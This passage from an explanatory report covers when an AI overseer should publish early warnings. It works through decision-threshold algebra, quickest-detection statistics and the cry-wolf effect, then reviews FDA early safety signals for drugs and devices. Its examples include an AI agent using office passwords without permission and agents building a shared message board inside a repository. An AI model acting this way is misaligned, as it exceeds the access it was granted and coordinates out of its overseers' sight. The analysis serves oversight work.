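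An overseer's false alarms are also more visible than its misses. Everyone can see a false alarm because the overseer published it, whereas a miss becomes visible only if the harm occurs, and outsiders will blame the overseer mainly if they learn that it had a signal and kept quiet. An overseer that thinks only of its own reputation will therefore be too reluctant to warn. But a silence that becomes public, as OpenAI's did over the wiki, may damage trust more than an honest mistake. Petersen and colleagues' results on vague reassurance are consistent with this, though they did not test concealment by an evaluator.

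### Warnings that nobody can prove false

The cry-wolf effect depends on people learning that a warning was false, and when the warning is about a rare catastrophe, they may never learn this. Suppose an overseer warns that a certain kind of AI system has a 5% chance each year of causing a disaster, while a critic puts the chance at 0.5%. Ten years pass without a disaster. The probability of this was 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, if the overseer was right, and 0.995¹⁰, or 95%, if the critic was right. The ten years therefore favour the critic by a factor of only 1.6. It would take about 65 years without a disaster to favour the critic by a factor of 20, and the systems would be obsolete long before then.

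The public will probably not do this calculation. After ten years without a disaster, many people will conclude that the overseer raised a false alarm, even though the evidence barely supports that conclusion. They may also mistake a successful warning for a false alarm, because when a developer fixes a flaw in response to a warning and no harm follows, the two look the same from outside.

An overseer whose warnings can never be shown to be wrong has no track record, so people have little reason to trust it over anyone else who predicts disaster. It can build a record by adding smaller predictions to its warnings that will be settled within months, such as that a second laboratory will see the same behaviour or that the behaviour will appear in the developer's usage logs. If the second laboratory doesn't see it, the overseer should announce that as prominently as it announced the warning,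 even though the larger danger is still unresolved.

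## How sure an overseer should be before warning

An overseer that may be wrong has to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of missing a real problem. A little algebra helps even though the inputs are rough guesses, because writing them down shows which ones could change the decision.

### Warning or permanent silence

In the password example, the concern is that the agent also uses passwords without permission in ordinary offices, and *p* is the probability that this is true. If it is true, a warning prevents a loss *B* because businesses move their passwords in time. If it is false, the warning costs *C* in wasted staff time and in sales the developer didn't deserve to lose.

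On average, a warning gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. Compared with saying nothing, ever, the warning is better when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

The simplest warning threshold is *C*/(*B* + *C*). With *B* = 100 and *C* = 10, it is 10/110, or about 9%. The unit doesn't matter, since 1,000 and 100 give the same answer. *B* includes only the loss that the warning averts, which may be much smaller than the total harm. If nobody would act on the warning, *B* is zero and no probability is high enough to justify it.

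A threshold of 9% allows for many false alarms. In the earlier example of 100 suspected dangers, only 40% of the weaker test's warnings were right, but that is still more than four times the threshold.

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced it to medicine, where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *C* is the harm of treating a healthy one. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) warns that the formula fails if the user counts the same uncertainty twice. An overseer would make this mistake if it defined *p* as the probability that stolen passwords lead to serious damage, and then reduced *B* because most thefts do no damage.

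### Warning now or waiting for a test

An overseer that doesn't warn now can usually still warn later. Suppose it could run a decisive test that takes a month. Some offices would suffer damage during that month, so a warning after the test would avert only 80 of the 100. If the concern is false, the test will reveal this and the overseer will avoid raising a false alarm.

| | Concern true | Concern false | Average result |
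|---|---|---|---|
| Warn now | +100 | −10 | 100*p* − 10(1 − *p*) |
| Wait a month, then warn if the test confirms the concern | +80 | 0 | 80*p* |
| Stay silent for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Warning now beats waiting when 20*p* > 10(1 − *p*), so the threshold is 33%. In general, the threshold is *C*/(*C* + *D*), where *D* is the loss that waiting makes unavoidable, here 20.

When *p* is between 9% and 33%, warning now is better than staying silent, but waiting is better than either. At 20%, for example, warning now gains 12 on average, waiting gains 16 and silence gains nothing. Two people arguing about whether to warn in this range can both be right, one that a warning would do more good than harm and the other that the evidence is too thin. Waiting is also best below 9%, as long as running the test subtracts little from the gain. If it subtracts 1, the test is worth running whenever *p* is above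 about 1.3%.

Waiting for a test result is less attractive when the test can be wrong. If a test catches 80% of real dangers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases, waiting is best only when *p* is between about 0.8% and 21%. Below that range, even a positive result would not justify a warning. Above it, warning immediately is better because the month's delay and the dangers the test would miss outweigh the false alarms it would prevent.

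Doctors treating tuberculosis face a similar choice. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review a South African study that presented doctors with invented patients who had HIV and possibly tuberculosis. From the doctors' choices, the researchers calculated how likely tuberculosis had to be before treating at once was better than waiting for a rapid test. The threshold was 97% for a stable hospital patient and 23% for an unstable one. The disease and the test were the same, but the unstable patient had more to lose from a delay.

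The same review gives a reason to distrust gut feeling. When asked directly, most doctors said they would treat a patient for tuberculosis only if the probability of disease was at least 20% to 50%. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and the treatment put the threshold at about 2% to 3%. This may be because doctors feel worse about causing a death by treating than about allowing one by not treating. An overseer may likewise feel worse about a false alarm, which is its own doing, than about a miss, which it can blame on someone else's product.

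### Changing one number at a time

The next table changes the starting example one feature at a time. *C* is again the loss from a false alarm, and *D* is the loss from delay.

| Situation | *C* | *D* | Warn now if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| A false alarm also costs 10 in lost credibility | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| A private notice halves the loss from waiting | 10 | 10 | 50% |
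| The decisive test takes only a week, and waiting loses 5 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| A low-key notice costs only 2 if false | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| No decisive test is coming | 10 | 100 | 9% |

The loss of credibility belongs in *C* even when a false alarm does no immediate damage. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), which simulates a town that receives flood warnings, calls this loss an "implicit cost". In one run, a series of false alarms reduced the town's trust and preparedness. A severe flood soon afterwards did more damage than in a version of the model without this effect, even though the warning was accurate. The simulation assumes that false alarms reduce trust, and nobody has measured how much they reduce trust in AI overseers. The 10 is therefore the least certain number in the table.

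Sending a private notice raises the threshold for going public, because the notice already achieves part of what a public warning would. The overseer can send the notice even when a real problem is much less likely, since a false alarm takes the developer's staff only a few hours of checking logs.

The table makes the low-key notice look better than it is by assuming that it prevents as much harm as the full warning. If it prevents only half the harm that a month's delay would cause, the overseer should wait silently when *p* is below 17%, publish the low-key notice between 17% and 44%, and issue the full warning above 44%. A graded response has an advantage over a single threshold because a small error in *p* moves the overseer only one step.

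In the last row, waiting amounts to never warning, so the threshold falls back to 9%. An overseer that says it is waiting for better evidence should therefore be able to name the test, the date and the result that would change its mind.

### Evidence that arrives bit by bit

Many investigations have no single decisive test. Instead, new transcripts come in every day, and each one moves the probability a little. Statisticians call the problem of when to stop watching and raise the alarm "quickest detection". Its study began in factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, where inspectors watched a stream of measurements from a machine that might go wrong at any moment.

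The mathematician Albert Shiryaev formalized the problem in the 1960s. The inspector wants the shortest average delay between the fault and the alarm, but must keep the probability of an alarm before any fault below a set limit. A stricter limit means a longer delay. Shiryaev assumed that the inspector knows the pattern of measurements from a working machine and from a faulty one, that the measurements are otherwise independent, and that a working machine has the same known chance *ρ* of failing in each period.

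After each measurement, the inspector updates *p*, the probability that the machine has already failed. The first step allows for a failure since the last measurement:

*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*ρ*

The second step uses *L*, the number of times likelier the new measurement is if the machine is faulty than if it is sound:

new *p* = *qL*/(*qL* + 1 − *q*)

If *p* was 10%, *ρ* is 1% and the new measurement is four times likelier from a faulty machine, *p* rises to about 33%.

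Shiryaev proved that the best policy is to raise the alarm the first time *p* reaches a fixed level. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, show why. Suppose each period of delay carries a penalty of 1 and a false alarm carries a penalty of *λ*. Raising the alarm now has an expected penalty of *λ*(1 − *p*), which falls in a straight line to zero as *p* rises to 1. Waiting has an expected penalty of *p*, because the coming period is wasted if the fault is already there, plus the expected penalty of making the best choices from then on. Waiting has the lower expected penalty when *p* is close to zero, because an alarm would almost certainly be false, and the higher one when *p* is 1, because an alarm then carries no penalty. The expected penalty of waiting follows a curve that never bends upwards, so it can cross the straight line only once, and the crossing is the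 threshold. The order in which the evidence arrived doesn't matter beyond its effect on *p*, because *p* already contains everything the measurements revealed.

The month-long test is a special case in which the danger either exists already or never will, and the next observation will show which. The threshold is then *λ*/(1 + *λ*). In the starting example, a false alarm was a loss of 10 and a month's delay a loss of 20, so *λ* is 10/20, or 0.5, and the threshold is again 33%.

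Veeravalli and Banerjee also simulated the trade-off between false alarms and delay. In the runs below, the fault had a 1% chance of starting in each period and shifted the average measurement by one standard deviation, about the size of the ordinary noise.

| Alarm when *p* reaches | Probability of a false alarm | Average delay, in observations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 5.9% | 8.9 |
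| 99% | 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 99.9% | 0.056% | 18.6 |

Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% cuts false alarms by a factor of ten and takes five more observations. Those are worth waiting for if each observation is an hour-long test run, but not if each is a monthly incident report. The delay also depends on how clear the signal is. In another of their simulated runs, the shift was only a tenth as large, and reaching an 80% threshold took about 500 observations. An overseer can be strict when evidence comes in quickly and clearly, but being just as strict when it is slow and unclear may mean never warning.

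Shiryaev's version counts every period of delay equally, but some harms compound. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes a version in which the harm from delay grows exponentially. If each period adds twice as much harm as the one before, the total after one, two, three and four periods is 1, 3, 7 and 15. The best policy then slightly raises the running total of evidence at every observation, so the alarm sounds on weaker evidence. Something like this may suit groups of agents that learn from one another, as on the message board that OpenAI's agents made inside Artifactory, where each new note could help every later agent.

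The theory is harder to apply to AI systems in use. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring a deployed model as a problem of this kind, but lists many things that can change at once, including users, prompts, tools and the rules for refusing requests. An alarm would show that the model's behaviour had changed, but not that the change was dangerous. And when a fault is new, no one knows in advance what measurements from a "faulty" model look like.

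### When people stop listening

So far *B* has been fixed, which assumes that people heed every warning equally. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) ask what happens if false alarms make people comply less. They start by assigning dollar values to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who run to help for an hour at $10 each cost $60, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should cry wolf whenever the probability exceeds 60/600, or 10%. (The villagers pay the $60 whether or not the wolf comes, so the net benefit of a correct warning is $540, and *C*/(*B* + *C*) gives the same answer.) With that threshold, as many as 90% of his cries could be false even if his probabilities were perfect, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding at a false alarm rate of about 67%.

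Roulston and Smith then let compliance depend on the threshold. In their simplest version, every probability of a wolf from 0 to 100% comes up equally often, and the share of villagers who respond equals the threshold. If the boy cries wolf only when the probability is above 60%, 60% of the villagers respond. The best threshold for the fable rises from 10% to 59%, and it stays at about 58% even when the villagers lose almost nothing by responding. With a 10% threshold, nearly every wolf prompts a warning, but only a tenth of the villagers respond, so the warnings avert about 10% of the losses. The boy misses more wolves with a 58% threshold but averts 38% of the losses, because more villagers respond. The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify it.

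An overseer should not copy that figure. Roulston and Smith assumed this link between threshold and compliance because it keeps the algebra simple, and they call the true relationship "poorly understood". The result also changes when they relax the assumption. If precautions cost 1% of the potential loss, strong evidence is common and people are fairly tolerant of false alarms, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts total costs by more than half. If strong evidence is rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain warnings and the forecaster can rarely issue one. Overseers worried about rare disasters are probably closer to the second case.

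An overseer can also keep people listening in other ways. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, model an authority that decides whether to order people out of a building. In the model, better threat detection can prevent much of the waste that the cry-wolf effect causes, and announcing drills as drills also helps. For an overseer, the nearest equivalents are a better test and the label that marks an interim warning as unfinished.

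Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to publish probabilities. A forecaster who says only "wolf" or "no wolf" has to guess how burdensome a response would be for listeners and how many false alarms they will tolerate. Saying "30%" leaves those judgements to the listeners, who know their own circumstances. The students in Bolton and Katok's game made better, though not perfect, choices when they saw probabilities.

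### An agency that guards its reputation

Overseers may also adjust what they say because they know people are judging them. In *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (2020), Saed Alizamir, Francis de Véricourt and Shouqiang Wang model a public agency, inspired by the World Health Organization (WHO), that gets early private information about a series of threats. It cannot force anyone to act. De Véricourt explains in *Warning against a pandemic* that countries look after their own populations and economies, while the agency's mission is to protect the world, so even a country that believes a warning may not want to respond. After each threat, the countries compare the warning with what happened and revise the agency's reputation, which is their opinion of how accurate its information is.

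The agency reports everything it knows only when its reputation is moderate. It sometimes plays down a threat when its reputation is low, and does so more as its reputation improves, while an agency with a high reputation sometimes exaggerates, and does so more as its reputation declines. The researchers find the same pattern when they allow for imperfect early information, disasters that arrive without notice and audiences that differ.

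This result concerns incentives, and de Véricourt wrote in 2020 that only statistical studies of real agencies could confirm it. He also argued that distorted warnings are not always bad for society, since they may make later warnings more effective. An AI overseer has less excuse for distorting its warnings. The agency in the model can do so because nobody else sees its information, but an overseer can remove much of that freedom by publishing its run counts and transcripts.

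A reputation for prompt warnings can also calm people. *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) studies situations like bank runs, where people who doubt their own judgement may panic and bring down a sound institution. If an authority promises a prompt alert whenever disaster is coming, the only reasonable course is to wait for the alert, and the panic disappears. Customers who hear rumours about an AI system might also wait if they trusted an overseer to speak up. But the promise is only as reliable as the overseer's ability to see the disaster coming, and few AI overseers could honestly make it about every danger.

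### Probabilities nobody can estimate

The formulas need a value for *p*, and critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can supply one for the largest AI risks. This is a real difficulty, but an overseer often needs to know only whether *p* is above the threshold. Suppose its staff can agree only that *p* is between 15% and 60%. If the threshold for a full warning is 33%, they can't tell whether to issue one. But a low-key notice that is just as effective has a threshold of 9%, so it is justified anywhere in that range.

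Sometimes even good data leave the question open. Djulbegovic and Hozo (2007), in *When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?*, replied to Ioannidis by applying the threshold formula to a cancer trial that researchers had stopped early. Among patients with cancer of the oesophagus, 88% of those on radiotherapy alone had died, compared with 59% of those who also received chemotherapy. On the most favourable assumption about deaths caused by the chemotherapy, the combined treatment needed only a 7% chance of being better, and they put the actual probability at 95%. On the least favourable assumption, the threshold was 41% and the probability 80%, but the margins of error overlapped, so stopping might have been a mistake. They add that costs and benefits are much harder to quantify outside medicine.

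A decision-maker who won't risk any regret over acting on a false finding must be 100% certain before acting, and no research provides that certainty. An overseer whose staff reject every estimate of *p* as too speculative may be applying this standard without noticing.

One method from quickest detection doesn't require the overseer to estimate beforehand how likely the danger is. The overseer keeps a running score, adds the natural logarithm of *L* after each observation, and resets the score to zero whenever it turns negative. If it raises the alarm when the score passes 6.9, which is about the natural logarithm of 1,000, it will make at least 1,000 observations on average before a false alarm. It can promise the public that rate. It still has to estimate how much likelier each observation would be if the danger were real, which is manageable for password theft but perhaps impossible for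 a form of misbehaviour nobody has seen before.

### A catastrophe so large that every suspicion passes

If *B* is 1,000,000 and *C* is still 10, the threshold for warning rather than staying silent permanently is one in 100,000. Almost any suspicion would meet it, including the suspicion that withdrawing a useful AI system might itself lead to a catastrophe. The overseer would then have to publish warnings that contradict each other.

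*D* is the loss from delay, and it is a mistake to use the size of the whole catastrophe instead. If a decisive test takes a month, *D* is the size of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that waiting that month would allow it to happen. If that chance is one in 50,000, *D* is 20 and the threshold is 33%, as in the password example. When a huge danger is still years away, the overseer has a strong reason to start the test today but only a modest reason to publish before the result.

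That answer fails when no decisive test exists, because delay then puts the whole 1,000,000 at risk. But *C* is unlikely to stay at 10 unless *B* also falls. If people believe that a system could cause a catastrophe, they will take disruptive measures, such as shutting down a product that millions use. If those measures raise *C* to 100,000, the threshold is back at 9%. If people do not believe the warning, *C* may be small, but *B* is small too, because an ignored warning averts nothing.

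Some precautions, such as asking a developer to keep its logs or another laboratory to repeat a test, take little effort and could matter a great deal. Even a very small probability of a very large disaster can justify these requests, but the probability would have to be much higher to justify telling the public to stop using a product.

### An overseer with a stake in the answer

Suppose a developer would cut off an evaluator's access after any public warning, and the evaluator values that access at 30. In the starting example, the evaluator's threshold for warning now rather than waiting rises from 33% to 67%, and its threshold for warning now rather than never rises from 9% to 36%. If it valued the access at more than 100, it would stay silent even with proof.

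Part of that 30 may be legitimate, because the public also loses when an evaluator loses access. If 10 of the 30 is a public loss and the rest is the evaluator's own income and standing, the right threshold for warning now is 50%, and any higher threshold reflects self-interest. Self-interest can also make an overseer warn too readily. If it expects alarming news to bring in donations worth 8, it will treat a false alarm as a loss of 2 instead of 10, and its threshold will drop to 9%. Outsiders see only the decision, so they cannot tell whether self-interest influenced it.

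The WHO's response to COVID-19 shows how hard it is to tell afterwards why an overseer was slow to warn. The WHO is funded by its member states, and at the start of 2020 it depended on one of them, China, for information about the new coronavirus. It declared an international emergency on 30 January, after its director-general had met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. In the interview *COVID-19*, Alizamir, De Véricourt and Wang (2020) suggested that this dependence might partly explain the delay. They also noted that critics had accused the WHO of exaggerating swine flu in 2009 and of playing down Ebola in 2014. Yet de Véricourt wrote that no definitive evidence of a conflict of interest had emerged, and that the agency might simply have misread limited and ambiguous early information.

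An overseer that keeps a record of its reasons for waiting should enter *C*, *D* and the resulting threshold in it before seeing any results. Better still, someone whose income does not depend on the developer could set the threshold, and the testers would estimate only *p*.

### Costs and benefits that fall on different people

The starting example adds everyone's gains and losses together, which hides who bears them. Suppose that in a false alarm the developer loses 9 of the 10 and its customers lose 1, while through delay the customers lose 18 of the 20 and the developer loses 2. If each side counted only its own losses, the developer would want the overseer to wait unless *p* was above 82%, while the customers would want a warning at 5%. They could disagree this much even if both were honest and calculated correctly.

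The combined threshold of 33% gives equal weight to losses for the developer and losses for customers. An overseer may reasonably disagree, for instance because the developer chose to sell the product and can better absorb a bad month. If it counts customers' losses double, the threshold falls to 22%. Djulbegovic and colleagues make a similar adjustment for patients, multiplying the harm of a treatment by how much the patient minds it compared with the harm of the disease. Unlike a patient, who can state that preference directly, an overseer has to choose weights on behalf of people who never hired it, so it should disclose them.

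The overseer can also set different thresholds for different audiences. Because a business can change its passwords so easily, the overseer can warn the business directly when the probability reaches 5% and warn the public at 33%. If the overseer can't identify or reach the people at risk, it can publish a low-key notice that gives the probability and recommends only the ten-minute precaution.

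## What drug and device regulators learned from early warnings

Nobody has measured how often an AI overseer's early concerns turn out to be right, or how much people lose by acting on a wrong one. Medicine has better data because the FDA has routinely published safety concerns about drugs before it finishes investigating them since 2007, and researchers have followed up hundreds of these concerns.

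### How a regulator finds a signal

Trials before approval are too small to reveal every side effect. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that a trial giving it to 3,000 people will include no cases. After approval, regulators therefore collect reports from patients, doctors and manufacturers about health problems in people taking the drug. The FDA's main database, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), holds about 24 million reports going back to 1969, according to an FDA presentation. In 2026 the agency began merging FAERS with its other reporting systems.

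Drug safety specialists use "signal" much as this report does. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* quotes the international definition, under which the suspected link must also be likely enough "to justify verificatory action".

One way to find signals is to look for events that turn up unusually often in reports about one drug. Suppose the database has 500 reports about a drug, and 20 of them (4%) mention liver failure. Among 100,000 reports about other drugs, 1,000 (1%) mention it. The proportional reporting ratio is:

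(20/500) / (1,000/100,000) = 4

A common rule of thumb is to flag a ratio of at least 2 if it is based on at least three reports and passes a statistical test. Staff then read the reports. A single report can also prompt an evaluation if it is striking enough.

The ratio cannot prove that the drug caused the reported problem. It compares reports with other reports, because the database doesn't record how many people took the drug without trouble. Many side effects go unreported, and two people may report the same case. The problem may also come from the illness being treated, so a hepatitis drug will attract reports of liver failure even if it protects the liver.

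Publicity also distorts the ratio. If a news story prompts 20 more reports of liver failure, the ratio in the example rises from 4 to 7.7, although the drug's safety hasn't changed. The FDA presentation lists media attention and class-action lawsuits among the influences on reporting. A regulator that publishes a warning may therefore receive many more reports that seem to confirm it. The editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* recommends looking for the same pattern in another country's database, where people report under different conditions.

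### Vioxx and the move to earlier warnings

The painkiller Vioxx is the best-known case of a late warning. The FDA approved it in May 1999. In the VIGOR trial, published in November 2000, researchers gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. About 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. Vioxx's maker, Merck, argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

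The FDA added the finding to Vioxx's label in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after the APPROVe trial compared it with a placebo. Patients had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events per 100 patients per year on Vioxx, compared with 0.78 on placebo. That is about one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year.

Peter Jüni and colleagues (2004) later pooled the Vioxx trials in the order their results appeared. By the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx had already had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as the comparison patients (95% interval 1.2 to 4.3). Jüni and colleagues argued that Merck should have withdrawn the drug years earlier, which Merck disputed.

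Warning patients in 2000 did not require settling that dispute. Whichever explanation was right, someone choosing between Vioxx and naproxen could expect a lower risk of heart attack on naproxen, and could have weighed this against the lower risk of stomach problems on Vioxx. An interim warning could have given both explanations and the practical advice that followed from either.

The FDA began overhauling drug safety in November 2004, but in 2006 GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA still had no criteria for deciding which safety action to take and when. In *Drug Safety Information* (2007), the FDA set out its policy on unconfirmed safety concerns and accepted that there would "always be some tension" between informing people early and having solid evidence.

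The policy dealt with several problems that an AI overseer also faces. The FDA would tell a drug's maker at least 24 hours before first publishing a concern, and might ask it to check facts, but the FDA would still make the judgement itself. In each notice, the FDA would explain how far its review had got and state that it had not concluded that the drug caused the harm. Rival companies generally could not cite a notice as proof that their own drugs were safer. If the concern proved unfounded, the FDA would publish a correction of "comparable prominence".

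On 1 October 2007 the FDA issued an "Early Communication of an Ongoing Safety Review" about bisphosphonates, a class of osteoporosis drugs (FDA, *CDER News Items 2007*). Congress had already made some early publication compulsory with a law passed in September 2007. It requires the FDA to screen its side-effect reports every two weeks and publish new potential signals every quarter (FDA, *Potential Signals of Serious Risks/New Safety Information*).

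The FDA published its first quarterly list of potential drug safety issues on 5 September 2008, and it named 20 drugs, according to PharmTech. The agency worried that patients would overreact. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, told patients "Don't stop taking your medicine" unless their doctor advised it, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Posts Quarterly Report of Potential Drug Safety Issues* (2008).

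In 2010 the FDA adopted one format, the Drug Safety Communication, for both unfinished reviews and firm advice. FDA's *2010 Drug Safety Communications* includes an "ongoing safety review" of the diabetes drug Actos for a possible risk of bladder cancer. Three weeks later, the agency used the same format to recommend against further use of the weight-loss drug Meridia, so readers had to notice the wording of the title to tell whether the FDA had reached a conclusion.

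### Device makers object to early notices

On 31 December 2015 the FDA proposed a similar policy for medical devices, such as pacemakers and artificial hips. The draft defined an "emerging signal" as new information that could affect patients' decisions or the balance of a device's benefits and risks. The agency would still be analysing this information, would not have fully validated or confirmed it, and would not yet have recommendations about it.

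Manufacturers objected strongly. Brennan (2016) reports in *Industry to FDA* that the trade group AdvaMed questioned whether the FDA had the legal authority to publish such signals. AdvaMed also argued that unconfirmed warnings without clear instructions would confuse doctors and patients and do "long-lasting reputational damage to valuable devices". It wanted the agency to define how strong the evidence had to be. Some companies asked for a chance to comment or check the data before publication.

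These companies had a commercial interest in fewer warnings, but the FDA itself had acknowledged that a notice could deter people from using a safe device. A patient who is afraid of a pacemaker cannot easily switch to another brand.

### The final guidance of 2016

The FDA changed the definition of an emerging signal in *Public Notification of Emerging Postmarket Medical Device Signals* (2016), guidance that does not bind the agency. The term now means new information about a marketed device that supports a new causal link with a harm, or a new aspect of a known link. The FDA must also have initially evaluated the information and decided that it could affect patients' decisions or the device's known benefits and risks. Information that is "unconfirmed, unreliable, or lacks sufficient strength of evidence" does not qualify.

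When the FDA finds a possible signal, a team of specialists gathers more data to learn whether the device caused the harm and whether other devices share the problem. The team talks to the manufacturer during this work, and the FDA tells the company again shortly before publishing, but the company cannot veto publication. The FDA can skip either contact if patients might be harmed in the meantime or if it cannot reach every manufacturer.

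The FDA lists 13 factors that may affect its decision to publish. Most correspond to a quantity in the warning threshold described earlier, although the FDA does not assign them numerical values.

| Quantity in the threshold | Matching factors in the FDA's guidance |
|---|---|
| *p*, the probability that the concern is true | Quality of the data; strength of the evidence that the device causes the harm |
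| *B*, the loss a correct warning averts | Likelihood, severity, duration and reversibility of the harm; number of people exposed; effect on vulnerable patients; chance of preventing or monitoring the risk |
| *C*, the loss from a false alarm | Benefit of the device; quality of the alternatives; danger that patients will go without treatment they need |
| *D*, the loss from delay | Time the FDA expects to need to finish its assessment |

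The remaining two factors are whether similar devices might have the same problem and how accurate the information already in public is.

FDA staff are to "strongly consider" notifying the public when three conditions hold:

1. The information supports a new causal link, or a new aspect of a known one, between a device and a harm.
2. The evidence is strong enough.
3. The information could matter for patients' treatment decisions or significantly change the device's known benefits and risks.

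The staff should make an initial assessment of whether to publish within 30 days of receiving the information, though they need not issue a notice by then. If they decide against publishing, they should reconsider within 30 days of receiving substantial new information. This second deadline helps keep a decision to wait from becoming permanent.

An FDA notice should describe the device and its known benefits and risks, and summarise the signal and the evidence for it. The agency should say what it knows, what it doesn't know, and whether it recommends any action and why. It should then post updates at least twice a year, even if there is nothing new to report, until it has finished its evaluation and published its conclusions.

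#### What the objections achieved

In the FDA's final guidance, the industry won a narrower definition and contact with manufacturers. It also won two new factors for the agency to consider, the quality of the data and the danger that patients will miss treatment they need. Mullen (2016) welcomed the changes in *FDA Finalizes Guidance for Notifying the Public*, a post on a blog for lawyers who work with FDA rules. She had worried that notices based on a "potentially" causal link could permanently damage a device's reputation.

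The FDA did not give AdvaMed a definition of sufficient evidence. The final text excludes "unconfirmed" information, but it allows a notice when credible evidence supports a causal link and the agency needs more time to reach "a more definitive conclusion", so "unconfirmed" cannot simply mean "not yet proven". The sensible reading is that the FDA should check that its data are sound before publishing but need not finish the investigation.

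The device guidance is still weak on how the FDA should end a warning. Mullen noticed that it says only that the agency "may" announce that it has finished and that no further action is necessary. The FDA could also warn doctors by letter and then post the all-clear on a web page that few of them visit. Unlike the 2007 drug policy, the device guidance doesn't promise to make corrections as prominent as warnings.

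### How many drug signals led to action

*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) examined all 603 potential drug safety signals that the FDA drew from its side-effect database and published in quarterly lists between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021, the agency had resolved 413 of them (68.5%). It had resolved 93% of those that were at least three years old.

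| Outcome of the 413 resolved signals | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA took some action | 322 | 78% |
| The FDA changed the drug's label | 319 | 77% |
| The FDA issued a safety communication or other public notice | 59 | 14% |
| The FDA took no action | 91 | 22% |

One signal could lead to more than one action. The 78% excludes the 190 unresolved signals. Counting those, the share of all 603 signals that led to action would eventually be between 53%, if the FDA acted on none of the 190, and 85%, if it acted on all of them.

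The FDA changes a label when it thinks a risk is worth mentioning, which is a lower standard than proof. Dhodapkar and colleagues therefore looked for published research on 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. The FDA had resolved 76, and the researchers found relevant studies for 57. At least one study supported the FDA's decision in only 17 of the 57 (30%). The Sentinel Initiative, which the FDA uses to check suspected side effects in large sets of health records, had published relevant assessments for just four signals, and none supported the agency's action.

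The other 40 decisions may still have been right. About 70% of the publications were case reports, which describe individual patients and have the same weakness as the original side-effect reports. A rare reaction may also need a larger study than anyone has funded. Dhodapkar and colleagues suggested that the FDA was either relying on evidence it had not published or acting without a thorough enough evaluation, but outsiders cannot tell which.

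The FDA can take years to resolve a safety concern after listing it. Its list for July to September 2019 included possible blood clots in the aorta among patients taking cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, and the FDA was still updating that entry in January 2025. But the same list also included a group of cancer drugs whose labels already warned of lung inflammation when it was published.

Publishing signals does not seem to have made the FDA act much faster. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions*, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, compared drugs from before and after the 2007 law and found no overall change in the time to the FDA's first safety action, according to AJMC. The law changed many things at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of publishing signals.

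### Varenicline, a warning that a trial overturned

Regulators can act strongly on an early warning that turns out to be mostly wrong. In November 2007 the FDA announced an early review of varenicline, a drug Pfizer sells as Chantix to help people stop smoking, after reports of depression, hostility and suicidal behaviour among people taking it. On 1 July 2009 the FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind. The reports were hard to interpret because quitting nicotine can itself affect mood, and smokers have higher rates of mental illness than non-smokers.

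The FDA also required a large trial, EAGLES, whose results Robert Anthenelli and colleagues published in 2016. Researchers randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, the drug bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. About half had a history of psychiatric illness.

| | Varenicline | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious mood or behaviour problems, no psychiatric history | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
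| Serious mood or behaviour problems, psychiatric history | 6.5% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24 | 21.8% | 15.7% | 9.4% |

The difference among people with a psychiatric history could easily have been due to chance, though the trial could not rule out a small real increase. The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016, more than seven years after imposing it.

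The trial also gives a rough idea of the harm the false alarm did. For every 1,000 smokers who chose the patch because of the warning, about 60 fewer would have stayed off cigarettes for those four months. But the FDA's first notice doesn't deserve all the blame. That 2007 notice described an unfinished review, and the FDA issued a much stronger warning in 2009 on the same sort of evidence. The FDA needed the trial to justify a warning that strong, but it could tell people about its review without waiting for the trial.

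### Antidepressants, a true warning that may have done harm

In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning that antidepressants increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. It had pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 young patients and found such thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those on antidepressants, compared with 2% of those on placebo. No patient in the trials died by suicide. In 2007 the agency extended the warning to adults up to age 24.

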